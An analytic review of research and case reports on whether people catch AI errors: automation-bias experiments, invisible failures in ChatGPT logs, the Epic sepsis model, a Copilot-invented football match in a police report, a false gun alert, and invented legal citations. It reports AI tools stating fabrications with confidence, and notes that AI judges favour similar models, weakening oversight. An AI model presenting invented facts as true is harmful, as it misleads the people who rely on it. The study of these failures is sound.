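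The drop in false alarms has at least two possible explanations. Some participants may have looked for the correct figure, found that the AI already had it, and changed their minds. Others may have had a doubt, right or wrong, and dropped it to avoid the typing. In the second case, people can let through an error they saw or suspected, and it then affects the decision just as an unnoticed error would.

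Workplace software often makes it more work to disagree with an AI than to agree. If a nurse can accept the triage tool's level 4 with one click but must write a reason to change it, she has the same incentive to accept it as the participants who had to type. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers behave this way when they must document why they rejected an AI's recommendation, but their experiment cannot answer that question.

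The checking-effort rule also predicts that people will check more carefully when doing so earns them more. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. This is a weak test of the rule, because a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence.

The researchers also made the AI's first three figures either all correct or all wrong, but this did not affect how people judged the next seven. This is surprising if people adjust their trust to what they have seen. But three examples may be too few to change their trust, and nobody told the participants whether their answers were right.

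Participants missed some errors for reasons other than laziness or trust in the AI. They caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number and about 77% of those in which it had taken a number from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke one of the reporting rules, even though the rules appeared on every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure, which they needed specialist knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity to recognise as correct. Taking more care would not have helped much with a figure they didn't understand.

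### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues asked some participants what they thought of AI and automation. Among the 1,230 who answered both surveys, those with a more favourable view missed more errors and were less accurate, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

Pearson and colleagues found something similar with the faces. Among participants who received AI predictions, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those who received human predictions, trust in other people made no difference. The researchers conclude that AI guidance "may be uniquely placed to engender biases in humans".

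That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The two groups followed the predictions about equally often, so the AI did not mislead people more overall. The questionnaires also measured different things, since the one on AI covered the benefits and dangers of the technology and the one on people covered whether others are generally honest. Someone can believe most people are honest without thinking they are good at recognising synthetic faces, so there was little reason to expect trust in people's honesty to matter.

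Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so the attitudes measured in both experiments may reflect some other trait. For example, people who tend to agree with statements in a questionnaire may also tend to agree with statements about emissions. Beck and colleagues could have tested this by telling some participants that a person had extracted the figures. If AI enthusiasts had accepted wrong figures just as readily when they were attributed to a person, their attitude to AI would not explain why they accepted them.

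### Deference or inattention

The three experiments that varied the label provide little evidence that people generally defer more to an AI than to a person.

| Experiment | Measure | Human label | AI label | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, harsh mark | Average distance from the fair mark | 1.39 points | 1.59 points | Yes |
| Teachers, lenient mark | Average distance from the fair mark | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | No |
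| Managers | Share of errors caught | 41% | 41% (both AI labels) | No |
| Faces | Predictions followed, out of 80 | 46.9 | 48.4 | No |

The West Point cadets also changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. The AI label seems to matter in some situations, such as when marks are harsh and perhaps in firms that already treat AI as staff, but its effects there are much smaller than the errors people leave uncorrected under either label.

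These results are weaker evidence about tools that people use every day. In an experiment, participants who see the label "AI" can judge the system only by the technology's general reputation, and they may not pay attention to a single label at the top of a page. A nurse who has seen the triage tool get hundreds of patients right has far more reason to defer to it. Treating an AI like a colleague can also be a mistake if the AI makes different errors or produces far more output for the reviewer to check.

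If the AI label is not the main reason people miss errors, ordinary inattention is an obvious alternative, though it explains some cases better than others. It fits the managers, who had 20 minutes for five documents. It is a weaker explanation for the participants who judged faces, because they had only one picture to look at and the predictions still changed their answers. They seem to have given weight to advice from any source, which is consistent with the belief-updating model. The participants who accepted emissions figures that broke the reporting rules may have paid attention but lacked the knowledge to notice the errors.

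The teacher experiment comes closest to separating deference from inattention, since teachers only had to count the correct answers on a list. Goulas and colleagues therefore interpret the extra gap under the AI label as deference. But the label could also have made some teachers read the list less carefully, and we cannot tell from the marks alone whether it did. It would have helped to ask teachers, after the marking, how many of the five answers were correct. A teacher who said "four" but had given a 5 or 6 had seen the evidence and either deferred to the suggested mark or had her own reasons for a low one, while a teacher who didn't know had probably never read the list. A group with no suggested mark would show how many teachers give low marks for their own reasons.

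Researchers could also vary the label and the effort in the same experiment, which none of these studies did. If having to type a correction discourages people equally whether the figure is labeled as an AI's or a colleague's, they are avoiding work regardless of the label. If it discourages them more when the figure is labeled as an AI's, they are using the label as an excuse to skip the work.

A clear difference between the labels could arise because people expect the AI to be more accurate than a colleague, rather than because they have a special bias towards AI. For some tasks, they would be right to expect this. To test this explanation, researchers could tell everyone that the author, whether AI or human, had been right in 90% of past cases. If the difference then disappeared, people had been responding to the accuracy they expected, and better information about the tool's record could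 change how closely they check it. If the difference remained, that information would not be enough to remove it.

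## Errors measured in tools already in use

Researchers studying a tool that people already use have to find the wrong outputs first, whereas researchers who plant errors already know which outputs are wrong. They might reread old conversations, for example, or compare predictions with what later happened to patients. Their error count is only as accurate as the reference answers they use. The advantage of studying these tools is that the errors are real and people have their own reasons to care about the answer.

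### Failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations dated April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote, without their names. Most of the answers came from two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

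Checking a single conversation can take a person hours of research, so Potts and Sudhof used newer language models as annotators. Three models each checked every conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the AI or a correction by the user. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, then received a summary of these signals, but not the conversation, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure and whether the user had reacted.

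By this count, 63% of the conversations contained a failure. In 12% of those, the user reacted, for instance by correcting the AI or complaining. In 79%, the user gave no sign of a problem, which Potts and Sudhof call an invisible failure. In the other 9%, the user reacted to one failure but not to another. A company that relies on complaints to find failures would miss most of these cases.

They sort the invisible failures into eight types. In a "confidence trap", the AI states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it, much as the triage nurse accepted the level 4. In a "silent mismatch", the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, but the answer is plausible enough that neither mentions the difference. For example, someone who asks for a shorter letter of complaint might get a politer one of the same length. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the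 user stops writing before the problem is solved.

Many users who leave without saying anything have probably noticed that the answer was useless. They may have searched elsewhere or asked a colleague instead of basing a decision on the error. The share of failures that misled someone is therefore probably well below 79%.

The number of single-message conversations also raises the figure. In 63% of conversations (coincidentally also the failure rate), the user sent only one message and so could not react to the answer. Among longer conversations, only 50% of failures were invisible. If every failure that drew a reaction occurred in a longer conversation, about 36,000 of the 49,000 invisible failures came from single-message conversations.

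The reliability of the AI annotators is harder to judge. On a sample of 10,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the second-stage labels for failures when they worked from summaries, compared with 86% when they worked from the conversations themselves. But two annotators who read the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. The models agreed less in the first stage, which supplies the evidence. Their agreement on whether the AI had made a factual error was 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Potts and Sudhof read samples of conversations while developing the categories, but they do not report comparing the final labels with the judgement of human experts.

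Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. They recommend that developers use their categories to monitor AI products, so their business benefits from a high rate of failures that ordinary monitoring misses. They have published their data and code, which lets others repeat the count.

The models they studied are also out of date, so the 63% is a poor guide to the tools people use now. Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. The original answers had failed in 41.7% of cases, and the new ones failed in under 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own answers along with the others, but the improvement is large even allowing for that.

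Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which the paper treats as evidence that the problem persists in better models. This evidence is weak because no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them. The mix of failures is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer models, went ahead without clarifying what the user wanted in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% in the original answers. It delivered more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%, which gives a reader more to check.

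### Skilled users object more

A user who knows how to work with a language model might catch more of its errors. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had another AI annotator rate the user's skill with the AI in each of about 21,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The most fluent users refined their requests and questioned the answers, while the least fluent mostly accepted the answers they got.

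Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. However, the most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to task difficulty, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale for the most fluent users and 1.5 for the least fluent.

The percentages look different when converted into numbers of conversations.

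| Out of 1,000 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 760 | 360 |
| User reacted to the failure | 29 | 378 |
| User reacted to one failure but not to another | 6 | 121 |
| User did not react to any failure | 205 | 141 |

The last two rows together show that the most fluent users let at least one failure pass without comment in 262 conversations out of 1,000, compared with 211 for the least fluent. The most fluent users caught far more failures, but by this measure they still missed slightly more because they encountered so many more. Someone who uses AI for harder work because she is good at using it is not necessarily safer from its errors.

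The comparison is also partly circular. The annotator rated fluency from the same conversations in which the failures occurred, and it counted passive acceptance of an answer as a sign of low fluency. Users who never objected were therefore likely to be rated low, so the finding that low-rated users seldom object adds little. A statistical model that adjusted for task difficulty and conversation length still linked fluency to more success and more visible failures, but it used the same ratings. A separate test of skill, taken before the conversation, would avoid the problem.

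### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Conversation logs rarely record what the user later decided. A fault in a child-welfare tool let researchers observe users' decisions directly.

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the hotline of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a call worker decides whether to have the family investigated. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses public records to estimate how likely the authorities are to place each child outside the home and how likely someone is to report the family again. The worker sees a single score from 1 to 20. If any child's placement score reaches 18, the screen labels an investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline one.

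After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated some scores as if, for example, a family had no history with child-welfare services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen up to December 2017. Most scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show how workers treated wrong scores, which nobody could ethically have tested by introducing errors on purpose.

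Workers used the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the families whose recalculated score would have made an investigation mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But they followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory on screen, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% when the true score was higher and about 30% otherwise. When an investigation should have been mandatory, they were about equally likely to order one whether the displayed score was correct or far too low.

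The later investigations suggest that the workers' choices were sound. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose true scores were higher and to 15% of the others. Nobody knows how many of the families the workers turned away needed help, because outcomes are known only for families who were investigated (the selective labels problem).

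De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the other information the workers had. They had heard the call and, unlike the triage nurse, could open records that still held the correct family history, in this case the county's. They had also made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to read the records. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. The researchers suggest that a list of the data behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, but might equally have convinced workers that they didn't need to open the records.

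The workers may not have recognised the errors. A worker who ignored the score and decided from the call and the records would still investigate more of the high-risk families, including those whose displayed scores were too low. She would seem to be correcting mistakes that she never noticed. The workers did give the scores some weight, but their own information could still produce much of the pattern. Some of these errors therefore went unnoticed and did no harm, because the decision did not depend on them.

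Workers were also less successful at correcting for scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose identical scores were correct. An unnecessary investigation is a commission error that harms the family, although call workers may see it as less serious than missing a case of abuse.

These results are more encouraging than most of the laboratory findings on wrong advice, and the kind of error may explain part of the difference. The false zeros were unrelated to how difficult a family's situation was, and the workers could get the correct information from another source. When a model gets a case wrong because the case is hard, the person checking it may find it hard too. The researchers could identify the wrong scores by rerunning the calculation only because the fault was in the data, not the model.

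### Epic's sepsis model

When rerunning a model cannot expose its errors, researchers have to compare its predictions with outcomes. They have done this repeatedly for a model that predicts sepsis, made by Epic Systems, the supplier of health-record software. Sepsis, which the woman in the triage example was developing, is an extreme reaction to an infection that can cause organs to fail. Treatment works better the earlier it starts, so the model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour. It can alert staff when the score passes a level that the hospital chooses.

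Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on the ranking measure from the radiologist experiment, where guessing scores 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the university tested the model on patients at their own hospital in 2021 and got 0.63.

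The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false. The model missed the other 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Many of the correct alerts added nothing, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

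Singh told the University of Michigan that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had not miscalculated, but it used billing codes, which vary between hospitals and are often inaccurate. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

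A model can look accurate under Epic's definition by using signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The first version of Epic's model even used antibiotic orders as an input. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, using an earlier cutoff for its predictions each time.

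| Predictions included | Accuracy (0.5 = guessing) | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had done anything that suggested sepsis, the model did slightly worse than guessing. The signs of treatment included blood tests ordered for a suspected infection, and in 85% of sepsis cases such a sign came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Some decline was expected, because any model has less data earlier in a stay. But a hospital that looked only at the first row would conclude it had a good early warning system, even though much of the model's apparent skill came from what doctors had already worked out.

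One hospital's result may not hold elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an average of 0.65, well below Epic's range. Nearly all the variation between the results reflected real differences between settings rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports independent results from 0.47 to 0.83, the highest of which matched Epic's highest figure. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, although these hospitals had the greatest need for reliable warnings.

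In response to the 2021 study, Epic said that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The Michigan hospital had set the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but also left more than 67% of sepsis cases without an alert. A higher threshold could not have changed the 0.63, which measures how well the model ranks patients and does not depend on the threshold.

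In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains further on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. The new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers left out predictions made after doctors had begun to act. Epic seems to have fixed the old model's main weakness.

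The comparison slightly favours the new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that Epic trained it on a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which Wong and colleagues also used for their reference answers. The old version had learned a different definition. This seems unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

A more accurate model can still produce mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. At the Michigan hospital, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, the new model would flag 25 of the 41 and miss 16. It would also flag 17% of the other 959 patients, or 163 people, so only about one flagged patient in eight would have sepsis. Nurses who keep finding nothing wrong have reason to take the next alert less seriously, and they may then miss an emergency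 that the model flagged.

The analysis also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises against using first-hour scores for anyone without one. These patients made up 10% of the sepsis cases in one health system and 30% in another, and the model gave no reliable warning before they became septic.

Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, also counts a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture, usually of blood, and gave antibiotics. A patient whom both the model and the doctors overlooked is therefore recorded as not having sepsis, and the model's low score counts as correct. This is the verification bias described earlier. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues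 acknowledge both problems. They found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which makes the second problem less of a worry but does not measure how many patients everyone missed.

According to Epic, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Independent researchers had published their doubts about the first version four years earlier.

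### Errors that several tools share

A hospital uses one sepsis model at a time, but people often deal with several AI tools. An applicant rejected by one employer's software can apply to another employer, and a lawyer who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot. Trying again helps only if the tools make different mistakes.

Suppose three employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and 10,000 qualified people apply to all three. If the tools' errors are independent, all three wrongly reject 10 people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10,000). If the tools make the same errors, all three wrongly reject 1,000 people. Each tool's error rate is the same in both cases, so no test of a single tool would reveal the difference.

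*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial services that classify text, images or speech, using 11 datasets. All the services misclassified the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When a service improved, most of the inputs it newly got right were ones that a competitor already classified correctly, so the improvement did little for the people whom every service had failed.

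Some overlap in the tools' errors is unavoidable. A mumbled word is hard for any speech-recognition system, and for human listeners too. If a reference answer is wrong, every tool that answers correctly is marked wrong, which looks like a shared failure. But difficulty does not explain all of the overlap. For images of skin conditions, Toups and colleagues found racial disparities in the pattern of shared failures among models but not among human doctors.

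Language models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on public tests and on a task of screening job applicants. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

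When someone checks one chatbot against another, agreement between two good models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain. The same problem affects research that uses AI annotators. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on most labels for the ChatGPT conversations, but they may have overlooked some of the same errors.

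Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models make the same errors in some uses and understate it in others. A badly written question can lead every model to pick the same wrong option. In open-ended writing, two models can make a much wider range of errors, but they may also repeat the same popular misconception. Neither study measured how often a person asked two tools, got the same wrong answer and acted on it.

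### Surveys of how often people check

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

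The 66% is a share of people, not outputs, so it includes both someone who sent a routine email without rereading it and someone who never checks anything. Skipping a check can be sensible when an error would do little harm, as the checking-effort rule implies.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 specific examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. This fits both the checking-effort and the belief-updating accounts. It cannot show whether confidence in the AI reduces critical thinking or results from the lack of it, since people who rarely examine a tool's output also see fewer reasons to lose confidence in it.

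People who distrust AI output do not always check it either. Sonar reported in its *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026) that 96% of programmers did not fully trust code written by AI, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells software for checking code, so it has an interest in this gap, but programmers are among the people best placed to check, because they can run the code and see whether it works.

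All these survey answers depend on memory and honesty, and "checking" can mean anything from a glance to an hour with the original documents. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, in which case the true rate of unchecked use is higher than reported.

People can report only the errors they know about, so better questions would not solve the main difficulty. An employee who answers that AI has caused no mistakes in her work may have had none or may have missed them all. The 56% who reported mistakes had found out about at least one, perhaps from a colleague or a customer, so the figure leaves out errors still unnoticed.

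A survey can even make careful people look worse. Suppose two offices each receive 100 wrong outputs in a year. The first checks most of its work and finds 80 of them, while the second checks little and finds 10. In a survey, the first office would report 80 AI errors and the second 10, although only 20 errors went into the first office's decisions and 90 into the second's. To learn which office has the bigger problem, someone has to compare a sample of each office's outputs, including those nobody questioned, with the original documents.

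## Case reports of decisions based on AI errors

Investigators in official inquiries can sometimes trace how one wrong AI output influenced a particular decision, because they read the documents and question the people who wrote them. Conversation logs and surveys seldom show this.

### An invented football match

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, were due to play the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, the city's Safety Advisory Group, in which the police, the council and others advise on safety at events, decided that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. The group followed the advice of West Midlands Police, who had at first planned to admit the supporters but changed their minds after looking into disorder at Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

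After heavy public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider the question on 24 October and asked the police to put their evidence in writing. In their report, the police stated that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, examined the report for the home secretary. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) cites a member of the force who traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

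The statement gave an opponent, a competition and a date, so it looked copied from a fixture list. PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* (2026) quotes a government adviser who said West Ham did play that day, but against Olympiakos.

Anyone who looked up either club's past results would have found the error. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later told MPs that staff had searched the web because they couldn't find the earlier fixtures in the system that football officers normally use. He was wrong about which search tool they had used, but if the rest of his account is right, the missing record was a warning. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's own procedure for checking intelligence, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report.

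PC Gamer's headline stated that the police had admitted basing the decision on "AI making stuff up", but the invented match first appeared in the report for 24 October, eight days after the ban. At most, it helped the group to confirm a decision it had already made. The sentence about West Ham was also weak evidence for a ban, since it reported no trouble at the match.

Other errors in the report mattered more than the match. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in all, and most of the other seven made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous than the evidence supported.

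| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| 500 to 600 supporters tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One Dutch report mentions a single assault on one driver |
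| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |

People can make such errors without AI. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when talking about a different match, in Paris, so someone may have mixed up the two matches. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption".

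However, AI may have contributed more than the invented match. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, cites confidential evidence in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The committee adds that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the ban, contained information from an AI search, but does not identify which claims came from it. According to Cooke, the police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, though the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

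Both inquiries blame confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. This explains the exaggerations about Amsterdam well but the West Ham match less well, because the match proved nothing about the supporters. Perhaps nobody checked it because so little depended on it. The committee also criticises the advisory group for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

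On 23 November, the Sunday Times reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the report. Guildford told the committee on 1 December that the reference to the West Ham match was wrong, but he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January 2026 he said, "We do not use AI", and said the match came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee that it had come from Copilot. He had learned this the previous Friday, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectors.

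The committee concluded that Guildford had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But other people in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out. The use of Copilot seems to have been unauthorised, which gave whoever used it a reason to keep quiet. Like the fast-track doctor who saw only the number 4, Guildford did not know that the output he relied on came from an AI tool, but unlike the doctor, he had more than a month to ask.

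The home secretary announced on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford. It was the first such declaration in two decades, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Guildford has since left the post. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that by September the police watchdog was investigating him and three other officers and staff for gross misconduct, and that the force had barred AI from similar intelligence work.

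### A cancelled alert

In the West Midlands, nobody caught the AI error before the report went out. Armed police came to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though reviewers had caught an AI error there within two minutes.

The county's schools use software from a company called Omnilert that searches images from about 9,500 cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was sitting with teammates and holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline:

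| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety managers and a safety official from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives |

Allen said in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that "like eight cop cars" came and that officers pointed guns at him.

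The principal did not know about the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, quotes the report at length. The alert had reached the principal as a text message with a link to a video, which the principal opened, paused and enlarged. According to the inspector general, someone zooming in this way on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after the police had cleared the grounds.

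The principal checked the image but not whether the safety staff had already dealt with the alert. Under the school system's rules, only the safety staff decide whether to call the police, and other administrators receive alerts just to keep them informed. Fifteen people received this alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

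The principal's call also left out information that might have made the police more sceptical. According to the timeline, the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". If that was all the officers heard, they couldn't have known that the report began with software, or that three people had looked at the image and rejected it.

Accounts differ on what the software reacted to. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general found that the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The report found no racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which can't be determined from a finding about the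 software.

School officials said at first that Omnilert had worked as intended. This is right in a narrow sense, because the system sends doubtful images to people who then decide. Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. An unreviewed alert was therefore weak evidence of a gun, but the principal treated it as much stronger evidence.

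The inspector general could not determine how well staff had learned the procedure. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person before the AI system went live, but the school system had no attendance records. The school system retrained administrators and police in November. By then Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where the police had stopped him.

### Invented legal citations

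By far the largest collection of documented AI errors comes from the courts. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions, with names, dates and page numbers.

The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, in which a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. He attached one of the invented decisions to his ruling, marked with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that, as a result, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, loaded the decision's full text and added links to the cases it cited, some of which led to other invented cases. The databases removed the text within a few days.

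Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It also includes a few cases in which AI use remained unconfirmed. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Many courts gave only a warning.

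These errors come to light so often because other people have the means and a motive to look for them. In Grimmer v. Citibank, a man representing himself in Minnesota cited several nonexistent cases in a brief. The bank's side pointed them out in its reply, he admitted using an AI drafting tool, and the court confirmed that the cases did not exist. A citation identifies one document in a public record, so checking whether it exists takes minutes. In terms of the checking-effort rule, the effort is small and the opposing lawyer gains from finding an error. By contrast, a manager reading an AI summary of a report has no opponent to check it for her.

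The kinds of error that courts find fit this explanation. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. To catch a misrepresentation, someone has to read and understand the real decision, so lawyers and judges probably miss more of these than of the other errors. If so, misrepresentations make up more than 26% of the errors that people file.

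The count of AI hallucination cases rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It more than tripled over the next ten months. More people now use AI to write briefs, and better detection may also contribute, but nobody has separated the two causes. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because it should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But opponents and judges check the briefs in front of them, and hardly anyone rechecks briefs from cases that ended two years ago, so more vigilance would produce mostly new cases.

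Counts of known cases differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning about suspect citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw had attached its own to 797.

Courts often have no direct proof that AI was involved and don't know which tool produced the error. Vaquill found that the database lists the tool as "implied" in 321 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers and "unidentified" in another 145. A judge who sees an invented case in 2026 will suspect a chatbot and will usually be right, but people misquoted and misdescribed decisions long before chatbots existed.

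In most of these cases, someone filed a bad brief based on unchecked output, but the judge learned of the error before relying on it. An error is more serious when it gets into the ruling itself. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, describes a federal court order in Mississippi that temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted passages that were not in the law and attributed statements to people who did not exist. The court said that a law clerk had used AI and that the draft should never have gone out, but called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 an appeals court threw out the injunction that followed the order and gave the case to another judge. An Oklahoma judge has also admitted that one of his orders cited two nonexistent cases after he used ChatGPT for research.

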